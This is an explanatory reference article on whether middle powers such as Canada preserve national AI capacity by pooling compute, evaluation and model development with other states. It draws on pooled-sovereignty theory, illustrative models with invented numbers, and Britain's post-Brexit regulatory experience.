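# International pooling of AI compute, evaluation and development, and its effect on national capacity

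## What do states pool, and what would it mean to keep national capacity?

International pooling of artificial intelligence (AI) means that several states share computing power, or test or build AI models together, and jointly decide matters that each would otherwise decide alone. Middle powers have the most reason to consider it. Chatham House, a London policy institute, uses that term for countries that cannot compete with the United States and China in AI but still want to influence how others develop, use and govern it. A middle power with a fixed AI budget can spend the money at home, on a national machine with national staff, or pay into a shared project, such as a supercomputer in another country, a joint testing body or a model that several governments build together.

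Canada is both funding its own compute and pooling with other states. The *Program guide* from ISED, the federal industry ministry, offers up to about C$890 million over seven fiscal years for a large AI supercomputer in Canada. On 30 October 2026 Canada also became the 39th participating state of EuroHPC. This European body pools European and national resources to buy supercomputers and fund research, according to EuroHPC JU's *Canada Becomes the 39th Participating State of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2026). Canadian laboratories and firms can now apply for time on JUPITER, a machine in Germany. JUPITER ranks fifth in the world and Canada's best machine ranks 95th, according to Clubic's *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs*. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, called the arrangement "access to a compute power no one can build alone",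 according to BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*.

Whether Canada has thereby gained national capacity depends on what counts as capacity, and on what one compares it with.

### Machines, tests and models

Compute is the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. Training is the long calculation that sets a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. Each use of the finished model also requires chips. Members of a compute pool share machine hours, so an hour used by one member is unavailable to the others. The machine is usually on the territory of one member, called the host state.

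Evaluation means testing what an AI model can do and what risks it poses, for instance whether it would help a user break into a computer network. States can share the test questions, the staff, the secure facilities for sensitive tests, and the results. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats system evaluations and secure evaluation infrastructure as separate research priorities. Unlike machine hours, a test report is easy to copy, so one member can use it without leaving less for another. Obtaining the report is harder. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* notes that developers often keep key information to themselves, and that tests before release do not always predict how a model behaves in use.

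The report behind that summary, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), is an example of a looser form of sharing. More than 100 independent experts advised on it, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. They shared a reading of the evidence. Knowing what the experts concluded is useful to a government, but receiving the report does not give it a laboratory that could test the next model.

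The third thing states can share is development, the building of a model. The most ambitious version would produce a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest general capability of its time. A program that only forecasts the weather would not qualify, however well it does so, and a frontier model can lose that status when better ones appear. Members would contribute money, researchers, data and compute, and receive the trained parameters. They could copy these freely, though each would still need chips to run them. They would also have to agree on what to train the model for, who may use it and when to release it.

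Governments have gone less far towards developing joint models. *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (Government of Canada, 2026) mentions work with LawZero, a Canadian research organisation that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to develop AI systems that are safe by design, but the declaration lists this only as a potential area for future cooperation.

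### Pooling and delegation

In AI policy, "pooling" mostly refers to sharing resources such as money, chips and test results. Political scientists use the word for sharing authority. A state can share resources without sharing authority over them. For example, it may use a shared computer without having a vote on how computing time is divided.

The standard distinction between pooling and delegation comes from *Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks, 2014). It defines pooling as joint decision making among member states, and delegation as their conditional grant of authority to an independent body, such as a secretariat. A secretariat with delegated powers may pursue its own agenda, while under pooling the other governments may outvote a member.

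To see whether delegation and pooling go together in practice, Hooghe and Marks coded the formal rules of 72 international organisations as they stood in 2010. For delegation, they recorded whether the secretariat could take the initiative in each of nine areas, including policy proposals, the budget and the admission of new members. For pooling, they looked at final decisions in six areas: policy, the budget, members who do not pay, admission, suspension and changes to the constitution. An organisation scored higher on pooling when it decided by majority instead of unanimity, when the decision bound its members, and when it took effect without each member's ratification.

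They then put both scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores had almost no correlation (r = 0.02), so you can't tell whether an organisation's members have kept their vetoes from how powerful its secretariat is.

An organization's scores for pooling and delegation can differ widely. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping safety, decides on regulations and its budget by simple majority, and its conventions become binding once two-thirds of the members have ratified them. It ranks in the top tenth of the sample for pooling, but its staff of 300 does little beyond secretarial work for committees of governments. In the Andean Community, which five South American states created in 1968, the general secretariat drafts legislation, prepares the whole budget and can take a member state to the Andean Court, yet the governments decide by consensus and have kept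 their vetoes. The Community ranks in the top quarter for delegation and the bottom quarter for pooling.

Hooghe and Marks also found that organisations with more members tend to pool and delegate more, while those with a broader remit tend to delegate more but pool less. An organisation with a single task typically departs from unanimity in three or four of the six areas, whereas one that covers 20 policy fields typically keeps unanimity in all but one. They argue that governments fear being outvoted on issues their own electorates care about, and that these issues are harder to predict when the remit is broad. Charles de Gaulle, for example, brought the European Community to a standstill in 1965 because he feared that majority voting would isolate France on farm policy.

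The study is a limited guide to AI because it measures written rules but not informal practice, and it covers established organisations, generally with at least 50 permanent staff, none of which was an AI pool. Still, the pattern suggests that states would probably want to keep their vetoes in a body that builds a general-purpose model, because its remit would in effect be as wide as the model's uses, from hospitals to armies. A body that only sets test procedures has a much narrower remit, so vetoes are less likely to survive there.

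OTIF, the intergovernmental organisation for international rail transport, is a partial precedent for the narrow case. It had 47 members in 2010 and decided by majority more readily than its size would suggest. Hooghe and Marks attribute this to the problem it handles, since states lose a lot by failing to agree on rail standards and little by giving up some control over them. Common procedures for testing AI models might be similar, at least until a test result threatens a member's own industry.

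An organisation's size also affects whether its members keep their vetoes. Organisations with three to six members typically require unanimity for everything. A small club of middle powers that bought a supercomputer together would therefore probably share the machine but let each member keep its veto. Such a club would not test some theorists' claim that a state can gain control by giving up its veto.

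### Why a list of assets does not measure capacity

The easiest way to judge a state's position in AI is to count what it has. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) does this for the layers of the AI "stack", the chain of inputs that runs from minerals and energy through chips and data to models and applications. By its count, Canada is a leader in two layers, data and models, and Germany leads in digital infrastructure and technical standards. The European Union has leading member states in every layer except computing hardware.

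The count is useful for finding dependencies, which is why Tanner and colleagues want it. But a pool's total overstates what a single member can do. The European total, for example, includes a great deal that Germany neither owns nor can call on.

Tran (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of 72 works on technological sovereignty and institutional learning. The review starts from the difference between having a resource and being able to use it. A model on a domestic server may depend on foreign chips, software tools and updates, and a regulator with strong legal powers may have too few qualified people to exercise them. Tran's main concern is whether an institution can revise its commitments when the evidence or the public purpose changes.

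Tran sets out five conditions for this. Institutions must recognise and retain relevant knowledge, pass it on to one another, protect people who raise serious challenges, have the authority to correct a decision, and keep a workable alternative. Tran calls the last condition "retained option value", and treats a list of other suppliers or a right to cancel the contract as weak evidence of it. A tested migration, a funded continuity plan and staff who still know how to carry out that plan are stronger evidence.

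A single number cannot adequately describe national capacity, as two hypothetical hospitals illustrate. In the first, an oversight committee can order the hospital to suspend an AI system, but the hospital cannot safely run the service without it. In the second, switching to another system would be technically easy, but nobody has a duty to consider a well-founded complaint. States in a pool could get stuck in the same two ways. One state might have a vote but no alternative to the pool, while another might have its own machine but no influence over the shared one.

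Tran also offers a simple equation for a stock of capability, C, in some particular field:

dC/dt = χI − D

Here I is the rate at which opportunities to gain capability arrive, χ (between 0 and 1) is the fraction that turns into lasting capability, and D is the rate of loss. An inventory gives a rough idea of I but little information about χ or D. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states each send 20 engineers a year to a joint testing body, so an inventory lists 20 training places for both. Each state also loses five experienced testers a year to private firms. In the first state, half the trainees come home and stay in public service, so it gains five testers a year. In the second, only two do, so it loses three a year.

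Tran does not assign values to these terms for any country, which is sensible given the published indicators the review examines. On the OECD's AI index for 2024, France and the United States both score 0.39 for jobs and skills, the median of the 38 countries covered. Their equal scores do not establish that the two countries could do equally well without a foreign supplier.

The five conditions are untested propositions. Tran chose the 72 works by judgment and kept no complete record of the search. The review is also mostly about public bodies and their suppliers, so applying it to states in a pool extends it beyond its main subject. Still, its central distinction between having something and being able to change course seems to apply to pools, which can easily provide the first without the second.

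### Say, access, skill and fallback

National capacity is what a state can do about AI. This reference divides it into four parts to show when a pool raises one part and lowers another. The division is the reference's own.

*Say* is a state's real influence on the pool's decisions. Suppose a member wants a tenth of a shared machine's hours for models in its own language. It has say if its vote, money or expertise can change the allocation, but very little if it can only speak at the meeting.

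*Access* is assured use of the pooled machines, test results or models when the state needs them. Canadian researchers have won the right to apply for time on JUPITER, but that use is not assured, because an application can fail or reach the front of the queue a month too late.

*Skill* is the people and working knowledge a state has at home. For example, a joint body might test a new model and send every member the report. If the developer releases an altered version six weeks later, members with skill can repeat the test themselves, while the rest have to wait for the next report.

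*Fallback* is what the state could still do if it left the pool, the other members shut it out, or the pool ended. A national supercomputer provides one kind of fallback. A saved copy of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, provides another if the state has chips to run it on.

Canada's rules for its own machine cover many of the same points. ISED requires that Canadian institutions decide who uses the system and for what. It also wants safeguards that limit a foreign party's power to cut off use, enough Canadian technical expertise to make those decisions meaningful, and supply contracts that limit lock-in where possible. It accepts foreign components. JUPITER's location alone would disqualify it under these rules, but Canada still joined EuroHPC, which makes sense if it wants access to more machines while keeping its own as a fallback.

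The parts can also conflict. Solomon told BetaKit that Canada would be open to making its new machine part of the European network. Doing so might well give Canada more say in the network, but it would weaken Canada's fallback if the terms promised other members computing hours that Canada could not quickly take back.

### Preserved compared with what?

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI capabilities alone, but that middle powers can preserve meaningful technological agency together. This claim needs to specify who preserves agency, since a group can hold its position while some members lose theirs, and the baseline against which preservation is measured.

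One baseline is the capacity a state had before it joined. The other is the capacity it would have had by now if it had stayed out. They can give opposite answers. Take a state with 100 units of compute that would have built up to 300 in three years on its own. It joins a pool instead, and after three years has 150 units at home and assured use of another 100. Compared with where it started, its access has grown two and a half times. Compared with staying out, it is 50 units short, and its fallback is half what it would have been. (Even this is too simple, since a shared machine may allow a single training run too large for any national one, and for some purposes that is worth more than the total.)

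Comparing capacity before and after joining a pool can also make pooling look harmful when it helped. A state might have 40 specialists when it joins a joint testing body and 30 five years later, which looks like decline. But if private salaries would have left the state with only ten specialists had it not joined, the pool kept 20 people in public service.

For Canada, the first comparison is easy because on the day it joined, its researchers could apply for better machines than any at home. The second is also fairly favourable, because Canada did not cancel a project of its own to join. It pays €99.3 million over four years to Horizon Europe, the EU research programme that partly funds EuroHPC, but Clubic dates that association to 2024. On those figures, it is hard to identify a Canadian machine that membership displaced.

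The government expects to name the builder of the national machine early in 2027, and ISED is aiming for delivery and substantial service 18 months after it signs an agreement. So even if all goes to schedule, this large new computer won't be an alternative to the European machines until about the middle of 2028. Until then, the alternative is what Canada has today plus whatever it can rent.

Both comparisons also have to account for change in the field. The computing power behind AI has grown exponentially since 2012, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards*, so a state that keeps exactly the compute it had is falling behind. "Before the pool" can mean the same number of chips or the same distance from the frontier, and the second is far harder to maintain.

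A government deciding whether to join needs to compare joining with staying out, but nobody can observe both outcomes for the same state. It can look instead at similar states that chose differently, though good matches are scarce. RAND's *AI ecosystems in the Netherlands and the UK* (2026) describes British policy as stressing domestic control and rapid expansion, and Dutch policy as stressing coordination and shared European assets. But Britain already has more investment and data-centre capacity, so a gap between the two countries in five years would not show what the Dutch had gained or lost by sharing.

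## Why might giving up a veto leave a state with more control?

A veto lets a government stop a joint decision it dislikes, but every other member can also veto a decision that government wants. According to the theory of pooled sovereignty, which starts from this weakness, states that share legal authority can gain control over outcomes that none of them controls alone.

An example with invented figures shows how large the effect could be. Six states vote on proposals, and each has an 80% chance of favouring any given proposal, independently of the others. Under unanimity, a proposal that one state wants passes only if the other five agree, which happens 33% of the time. If four votes are enough, it passes 94% of the time. But a proposal that the state opposes, which it could previously have vetoed, now passes 74% of the time. Across all proposals, the state gets the outcome it prefers 46%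 of the time with the veto and 81% of the time without it.

One objection is that some defeats matter far more than others. David Lake, a political scientist whom Hooghe and Marks quote, argued that much of the concern about international organisations is about pooling, where other governments can outvote one's own. The same figures suggest that a state should keep its veto if an unwanted decision does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a wanted decision does good. It should also be warier of giving up the veto if its interests regularly differ from those of the other five, because assuming independent votes then makes majority rule look better than it is.

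### Trading legal authority for influence

The phrase "pooling sovereignty" came into this literature from work on the European Community (EC), the forerunner of the European Union (EU). In a 1991 chapter on changes in the EC's institutions during the 1980s, Keohane and Hoffmann described pooling as "sharing the capability to make decisions among governments". Governments did this through qualified majority voting, in which a proposal needs more than a simple majority but not everyone's consent. The governments made these decisions themselves in the Council of Ministers, so they pooled authority without delegating it.

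Keohane and Hoffmann weighed three explanations for the changes: that integration in one field creates pressure to integrate others, that competition in the world economy pushed governments together, and that governments' preferences had converged. The usual argument for pooling AI resembles the second, since it starts from the premise that no middle power can match its foreign competitors.

Keohane (2002), in a chapter of *Power and Governance in a Partially Globalized World* first published in 1995, offers one explanation of why a self-interested government would agree to be outvoted. He sees sovereignty itself as an early bargain of mutual restraint. European rulers each had reasons to meddle in their neighbours' territory, but meddling encouraged civil wars and weakened monarchs in general. Each therefore accepted a rule against intervention on condition that the others did too. On this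 reading, even the classic sovereign state had given up some freedom abroad to be more secure at home.

Keohane then argues that economic interdependence changed what sovereignty is good for. Firms make decisions globally, and other states' policies have large effects inside a state's borders, so supreme legal authority over a territory no longer brings control over what happens there. But other states still care about that authority, and the state can use it to their detriment or trade it for influence over their policies. Keohane calls sovereignty in this situation a "bargaining resource". For example, a government might give up its freedom to set its own product rules in return for a vote on the rules its exporters face in five other countries.

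A bargain like that is of little use if the other side can ignore it. In his earlier book *After Hegemony* (1984), Keohane argued that international institutions help by making agreements easier to reach and monitor, supplying information, and making promises more credible. He relied on reciprocity and reputation to keep states to their word, and he did not expect harmony. He thought governments in the EC had used common institutions for their own ends, sometimes to their partners' detriment.

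He also noted a drawback that matters a great deal for a state's fallback options. A state might find it impossible in practice to recover authority it had bargained away to the EC, whereas a state in a looser arrangement could probably take its authority back, though it would lose something by doing so.

Keohane's later article *Ironies of Sovereignty* (2002) examined who accepts such bargains. He found that the United States, where the first republican critique of sovereignty began, had become one of the concept's firmest defenders, while the EU had moved away from the classical view. He thought the EU might serve as a model for troubled regions, but worried that this difference could set democracies against one another. *USA-EU* (Vercauteren, 2005) disputes the contrast and argues that a common "multilevel sovereignty" is emerging on both sides, with power spread from the local level to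 the global. If Keohane is closer to the truth, middle powers that pool their AI resources can't assume that the United States will see shared authority as they do.

The economic historian Alan Milward went further in *The European Rescue of the Nation-State* (1992). He argued that after the Second World War, West European governments promised their voters jobs, welfare and secure farm incomes, and integrated where they could not keep those promises alone. In his account, integration helped to restore the nation-state. Hedetoft, in *Sovereignty Revisited*, similarly describes the EU as a "shield" behind which a state's sovereignty changes in scope but gains in influence. Milward's version of the theory is the closest to national capacity as this reference uses the term, because he asks what a state managed to do for its citizens.

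### How authority and control can move in opposite directions

Much of the argument over whether a state loses sovereignty by pooling comes from using "sovereignty" to mean several things. The political scientist Stephen Krasner distinguished four of them, and *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) applies his distinctions to AI.

*International legal sovereignty* is recognition by other states. *Westphalian sovereignty*, named after the peace settlement of 1648, means that no outside actor has authority inside a state's territory. *Domestic sovereignty* covers how a state organises public authority and how effectively that authority controls what happens within its borders. *Interdependence sovereignty* is the ability to regulate what crosses the border, such as goods, people, capital and information. The first two are about the right to decide, interdependence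 sovereignty is about control, and domestic sovereignty involves both.

If a state joins a pool that decides by majority which AI models companies may sell in the members' markets, other states still recognise it as before, and it needed that recognition to sign the treaty. Its Westphalian sovereignty falls, because foreign governments gain a binding say over what is legal on its territory. Its interdependence sovereignty may well rise, since a developer that would ignore the rules of one small market might comply with rules shared by six. Its domestic sovereignty could rise or fall, depending on whether its regulators can enforce the joint decision.

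A government can therefore be right that the pool increased the state's control, even if its opposition is also right that the pool reduced the state's authority.

Governments' worries about AI also involve different kinds of sovereignty. Yew and colleagues describe the reaction in South Korea when GPT-4, an OpenAI model, described ownership of the Dokdo islands as disputed between Japan and South Korea, contradicting the South Korean government. The episode encouraged Korean efforts to build national models. Yew and colleagues class this concern as Westphalian because it is about outsiders shaping a nation's language and knowledge. A jointly built model would not necessarily remove it, since the other members could outvote South Korea on the same question. By contrast, Singapore and Rwanda developed an *AI Playbook for Small States* for a forum of 108 countries, which Yew and colleagues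 treat as a matter of international legal sovereignty, in which small states gain standing through a recognised coalition.

### Is sovereignty something a state can share?

Glencross reports in *Federalism, Confederalism and Sovereignty Claims* that Robert Jackson, a scholar of international relations, considers it a misuse of language to treat sovereignty as a resource that one party can transfer to another, as Keohane does. The objection rests on the view that sovereignty is a status, like legal adulthood. An adult can let someone else manage her money without giving up any part of her adult status.

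Alexander Hamilton made a related complaint in the 1780s while defending the proposed American constitution. He thought a union and its members could not both be sovereign, and that a league could enforce its decisions on a sovereign member only by going to war. An essay from the Hoover Institution, an American research institute, contrasts this with the EU, whose members largely accept common decisions without any threat of force. The essay borrows an explanation from the legal scholar J.H.H. Weiler, who describes the EU as combining a legal order like a federation's with a political order in which the governments keep most of the power.

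However, the essay attributes much of the EU's success to its members all being liberal democracies, which do not expect to use force against one another. An AI pool with a more mixed membership could not assume that its members would be as willing to give up their vetoes.

Jackson's objection to the term "pooled sovereignty" seems right, but it is less damaging to the theory. Members of a pool can remain sovereign states while agreeing to exercise certain rights together. Glencross gives several signs that EU members have done so. They still need unanimity to amend the treaties, admit new members or decide on taxation, and the Lisbon Treaty sets out how a member can leave. Keohane's claim about control would survive if "shared decision rights" replaced "pooled sovereignty" throughout his argument.

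The distinction between status and ability is still useful in practice. Nobody can transfer sovereignty in Jackson's sense, and a state that leaves a joint testing body recovers the full legal right to test AI models on the day it leaves. But it may need years to recover the ability if its testers took jobs elsewhere while the joint body did the work.

### Who becomes stronger when the state does?

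Moravcsik (1994), in *Why the European Union Strengthens the State*, argues that international cooperation shifts power at home towards the national executive (the head of government or the minister in charge) and away from parliaments, interest groups and other domestic opponents. He mainly uses "the state" to mean this executive, so his argument supports the claim that pooling raises national capacity less directly than the title suggests.

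Moravcsik starts from a simple model in which the executive acts on behalf of many groups at home, and those groups can veto a policy or punish the government for it later. The executive's "win-set" is the set of policies it can adopt without provoking either response. Earlier theorists had stressed that a negotiator may want a small win-set, because it lets them tell a foreign counterpart, "my parliament will never accept that". Moravcsik thinks that executives usually care more about getting their way at home, so they want a larger one. He describes four ways that cooperation enlarges it.

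- **Initiative.** Executives conduct the negotiations, so they decide what reaches the table. Parliament usually sees the agreement once it is complete and must take it or leave it. Reopening the text would mean renegotiating with every other government.
- **Institutions.** Foreign policy goes through procedures that give opponents fewer chances to amend or block. Some agreements need no ratification at all. In France, according to Moravcsik's figures, the National Assembly had a part in implementing only 8% of European directives.
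- **Information.** Ministers who attend the meetings learn the technical details and find out what other governments would accept. Their critics at home have to pay to discover the same things, and can't easily check a minister who blames an unpopular policy on foreign partners.
- **Ideas.** An executive can present a policy as part of a larger common cause and point to the support of other governments, which makes the policy harder to attack at home.

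The European Council illustrates several of these. Heads of government created it in 1974, and each brought only one assistant to its meetings. Edward Heath, a former British prime minister, recalled that its main purpose was to let them propose compromises that ministers, officials or domestic groups might otherwise have blocked.

Moravcsik accepts that majority voting weakens a state externally, because a coalition of other governments can outvote it. But he argues that it strengthens the executive at home, because an interest group that has captured one government can no longer count on that government's veto. Margaret Thatcher's government at first opposed formalising majority voting for the single market, but later accepted it for the sake of economic reform. The change would also make it harder for the House of Commons to press for protectionist measures.

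Phelan, in *Does the European Union Strengthen the State?*, doubts that the effect was large in Europe. He finds the mechanisms convincing in theory but points out that European executives already dominated agendas, procedures and information for domestic reasons. If so, European integration could not have added much. He even suggests that governments may have been able to integrate because their parliaments were already weak. Phelan wants researchers to measure what cooperation adds to each country's existing system. A state judging an AI pool likewise has to compare joining with staying out.

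More important for AI policy, none of the four mechanisms requires the state to become better at anything. Phelan notes that they would work even if cooperation produced no tangible gains. For example, a minister might want a national contribution to a joint AI testing body, while a budget committee would rather spend the money elsewhere. The minister signs an agreement with five other governments, and the committee then feels unable to refuse. The executive has gained power over the legislature, but the country does not yet have any more people who can test a model.

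Giving up a veto might benefit a state indirectly, by insulating its government from domestic pressure. In Moravcsik's account, executives insulated from narrow interests can adopt policies that help the public a little and hurt a powerful group a lot. A government under pressure from a domestic AI company to accept weak tests could use a joint standard as a reason to refuse, which would increase what the state can do. However, this insulation would not replace technical skill, and it could also protect a minister who had joined a bad pool.

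### An illustrative pool of six states

Control over a shared product is different from the ability to make it at home. A simple example, with invented numbers, helps show when that control can make up for losing that ability.

A useful AI capability costs 10. Each of six states has 2 to spend, and spending it alone buys a capability worth 1. Together they have 12, so they can pay for the full capability, which is worth 10 to any member that can use it. A member has a 50% chance of being able to use it when the need arises. Meanwhile its capability at home has decayed from 1 to 0.3, because the money and the best staff went to the pool. While the pool works, the member can expect

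0.5 × 10 + 0.3 = 5.3

compared with 1 if it had stayed out. If the pool ends, the member has 0.3.

| Change to the example | Member's expected capability while the pool works | Capability if it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 1 |
| The chance of use falls from 50% to 5% | 0.8 | 1 |
| The product suits the other members and is worth only 1 to this one | 0.8 | 1 |
| Members must divide the product equally | 1.13 | 1 |
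| Members must divide it, and home capability decays to 0.1 | 0.93 | 1 |

On average, joining is the better choice. With the other numbers unchanged, staying out would be better only if the chance of use fell below 7%. Joining would still be about as good as staying out if the state thought the pool had only a 14% chance of still working when needed.

These results depend heavily on assuming that five times the money buys ten times the capability. If the pool's product were worth only 1.4, joining and staying out would tie. The example also assumes that one member's use takes nothing from the others, which is plausible for a test report or a set of trained parameters but not for machine hours. If members have to divide the product, most of the advantage disappears.

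A vote matters here because members must choose what to build. According to the theory, a small influence over something large can be worth more than full control over something small. Suppose the product is worth 10 to a state if the pool adopts the design that state needs, and 1 otherwise. Even a 5% chance of winning that vote makes joining slightly better on average, at 1.03.

An average is misleading if the bad outcomes come when a state most needs AI capability. Suppose nine in ten needs are routine and the tenth is a crisis. The pool meets five of the nine routine needs but is always closed in the crisis, perhaps because the host state takes over the machine. Access is still 50% overall, but in the crisis the member has a capability of 0.3, while a state that stayed out has 1. If a hospital network or an army needs at least 0.5 to keep operating, a surplus in ordinary years won't help,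 because nobody can store unused AI capability.

The pool could partly meet this objection from its own budget. The six states contributed 12 for something that cost 10. If the pool returned the remaining 2, each member would have a third of a unit to spend on keeping staff and equipment at home. If this held home capability at 0.6, the member would expect 5.6 while the pool worked and have 0.6 if it ended, which is enough to get through the crisis.

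The spare 2 could also protect the pool if one state leaves. If the costs recur, the other five can still pay them, but a second departure would end the pool. Members would have to choose between the two uses, because money sent back to member states can't also cover a missing contribution.

### A planner's choice between control and openness

Singh and Sengupta (2025) state the trade-off more formally in *Sovereign AI*. Both work at the consultancy Accenture but write in a personal capacity. In their model, a planner divides a fixed budget among four "pillars" of AI sovereignty: data, computing infrastructure, control over models, and alignment with local languages and values. The planner also chooses a level of openness, O, between 0 (self-sufficiency) and 1 (a highly networked country). Openness includes joint research, open models and the use of foreign cloud services.

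Spending on each pillar has diminishing returns, so the planner should divide the money so that the next unit adds the same amount of sovereignty whichever pillar it goes to. Data and compute also reinforce each other. Control over models rises with their product, so data adds nothing through this channel if the country has no compute. This is encouraging for a pool, because assured time on a shared machine could make a member's national data more valuable.

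The planner maximises

W = αS + (1 − α) g ln(1 + kO) − λpO

Here S is the sovereignty index built from the four pillars, and α is the weight the planner gives it. The middle term is the benefit of openness, with g setting its size and k how quickly it levels off. The last term is the cost of exposure to foreign suppliers, where p is the cost per unit of openness and λ the planner's sensitivity to risk. Setting the marginal benefit of openness equal to its marginal cost gives the best level:

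O* = (1 − α)g / (λp) − 1/k

The planner chooses 0 if the formula gives a result below 0, and 1 if it gives a result above 1. With g = 1, k = 4, λ = 1 and p = 0.5, which are again invented values, a planner with α = 0.7 should choose openness of 0.35. A planner who cares less about sovereignty, with α = 0.5, should choose 0.75. If exposure becomes more dangerous and p rises to 1.25, the planner with α = 0.7 should close the country off entirely.

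Singh and Sengupta conclude that most countries should choose a course between the extremes, which they call managed interdependence. They advise India to keep research partnerships and imported chips but run AI for sensitive public services on domestic machines, with exit terms in contracts and domestic fallbacks for critical work. This advice is sensible, but the equations support it less than they appear to. Because the benefit curve flattens while the cost rises in a straight line, a middle answer is likely from the start, though modest changes in the numbers can still produce an extreme one, as the last example shows. They have not estimated these openness parameters for any country.

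Unlike the theory of pooled sovereignty, the model makes sovereignty, S, depend only on the planner's spending at home. Openness brings benefits and risks but can never increase S. Keohane claimed that a state can gain control through a shared arrangement because it gains influence over what others do. The model has no votes and no other members, so buying cloud services from a foreign company and co-owning a supercomputer with a vote on its use could count as the same amount of openness. To compare them, a planner would need to add a term for the state's say in shared decisions and let domestic skill change over years of relying on others.

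### What the theory takes for granted

Pooling increases control only if the shared effort produces something that the members could not each buy separately. This is likely in some AI work, such as a training run that needs more chips in one place than any member has, because smaller machines in separate countries won't do the same job. The gain is doubtful in other work. Governments that each want to adapt a small model to their own language may gain little from scale and lose a good deal by waiting their turn.

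The product also has to be available when a member needs it. Keohane could rely on reciprocity because EC governments dealt with each other constantly, and a member that broke its word on one matter could expect retaliation on the next. Members of a single-purpose AI pool have fewer ways to retaliate. If the other members never needed Canada's computing time, for example, Canada could not easily punish them for refusing it access to theirs by withholding its own.

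Finally, the members need authority over whatever they are pooling. EC governments had the legal power to set their own tariffs and market rules, so their joint decisions bound the firms that traded in their markets. Six governments that buy a supercomputer have similar authority, at least over its use. But if they vote to inspect a model whose developer is in another country, they can enforce that decision only if they also control something the developer wants, such as access to their markets or public contracts. Hedetoft calls national independence "licensed sovereignty" when the means of ultimate control lie outside the country. States in that condition could abolish every veto among themselves and still need the developer's permission to inspect the model.

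## What happened to national capacity in earlier pools?

When the United Kingdom left the EU's regulatory system on 31 December 2020, it regained legal authority over food products, chemicals and aircraft designs that it had long shared with other member states or left to EU agencies. Keohane had worried that a state might find it impossible to take such authority back. Britain did so on schedule, but it then had to find people who could exercise that authority. Its departure is therefore a good test of whether a state can fall back on its own capacity after leaving a pool.

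Brexit was also a fairly easy test. Britain had more than four years' notice after the 2016 referendum, and it copied EU rules into its own law, so its regulators did not have to write new ones first. The regulators also received extra money to prepare. A state whose partners suddenly shut it out would have none of these advantages.

### Food and chemicals

The National Audit Office's *Regulating after EU Exit* (2022) examined three regulators nearly 18 months after the Brexit transition period ended. One was the Food Standards Agency (FSA), which took over from European bodies the job of assessing products that need approval before sale, such as food additives and genetically modified organisms. The FSA had expected about 150 applications a year, half the number its European counterpart received. At the end of its first year it was working on 428, and it had stopped some policy work to free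 staff for them.

Much of this surge had little to do with lost skill, because many applications were for foods containing cannabidiol, a cannabis extract, that were already on sale and now needed approval. The size of the FSA's risk assessment unit is a better sign of what pooling had done. The unit had about ten posts in March 2018, when the European Food Safety Authority still assessed these products for the whole EU. By February 2022 it had 61 and was aiming for 90.

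The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates chemicals, had a harder time. Its chemicals division grew by 46%, from 243 staff in September 2020 to 355 in March 2022. That figure slightly overstates the recovery, because the division had between 257 and 275 staff from 2018 to early 2020 and shrank just before the break. The increase from the earlier peak of 275 was 29%. The division still had 77 unfilled posts in February 2022 and wanted 550 staff by March 2024.

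Experienced toxicologists were scarce, so HSE mostly hired people at graduate entry level, who take up to five years to become fully competent. Training took a quarter of the division's working time in 2021–22, and HSE told the auditors that its capacity to train newcomers limited how fast it could grow. This limit matters for any state that plans to rebuild its expertise after leaving a pool, because the few experts who stayed have to train however many recruits the state can pay for.

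In the meantime HSE could do only a fraction of what the EU did. Under REACH, the EU's system for registering and evaluating chemicals, member states had shared the evaluations. Under the British version, HSE carried out none in 2021–22 and planned two for 2022, while the EU planned four for 2022 and another 23 for the next two years. HSE received 414 applications to approve biocidal products, such as disinfectants and pest killers, and completed 39 evaluations. It also still relied partly on the EU's findings. It asked ministers for permission to start six urgent reviews of pesticide ingredients, five of them in response to EU assessments.

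Regulators also lost access to data, a problem that recruitment could not solve. HSE could no longer see the safety data behind EU registrations, and the companies that had registered chemicals in the EU did not always have the right to reuse those data in Britain. Industry estimated that replicating the data could cost up to £800 million. The FSA lost full access to the EU's rapid alert system for unsafe food, and it initially estimated that it needed about 65% more staff time to exchange the same information by other means.

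The FSA also lost informal influence after Britain left the EU. It had co-chaired a working group on food fraud within a network of European food safety agencies, but the network asked Britain to leave at the end of 2021. The FSA has tried to make up for this elsewhere, and in November 2021 one of its directors became chair of the commission that sets international food standards.

*Regulating after EU Exit* (2022), a report by Parliament's Committee of Public Accounts that followed the audit, described regulators as still short of toxicologists, lawyers, economists and vets. In autumn 2021 the Food Standards Agency had 210 official vets available when it typically needed 260. The vet shortage is weak evidence about pooling, because Britain had never handed meat inspection to an EU agency. It had relied on vets from the EU, who had to pass an English test to register after Brexit.

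The same difficulty affects most of the British figures, which combine the effects of lost skill, new duties, a smaller labour market and ordinary budget politics. Baroness Whitaker made the point about budgets in the House of Lords in April 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Chemicals (Health and Safety) (Amendment, Consequential and Transitional Provision) Regulations 2026 Debate*, 2026). After its overall budget fell by 43% between 2010 and 2020, HSE had to fund a 40% increase in its chemicals workforce and also became the regulator for building safety. It would have struggled with any large new task in those conditions.

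The trouble mostly did not ease after the first few years, which suggests that the transition was not its only cause. In *Market Authorisations*, a paper for the FSA's board, Sudworth (2025) counted 415 applications in the queue at the end of October 2025, almost as many as four years earlier. Ministers had authorised 101 products since the break, or about 21 a year. At that rate, the queue would take 20 years to clear if every application succeeded, and many will not. Applications took more than two years on average, excluding time spent waiting for companies to answer questions.

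The chemicals regulator, HSE, responded to its backlog by proposing to rely on the EU again. In the summer of 2025 it consulted on rule changes that, according to the product-testing company UL, include recognising EU approvals of biocides. The EU had already approved more than 330 combinations of active substance and product type that Britain had not yet evaluated.

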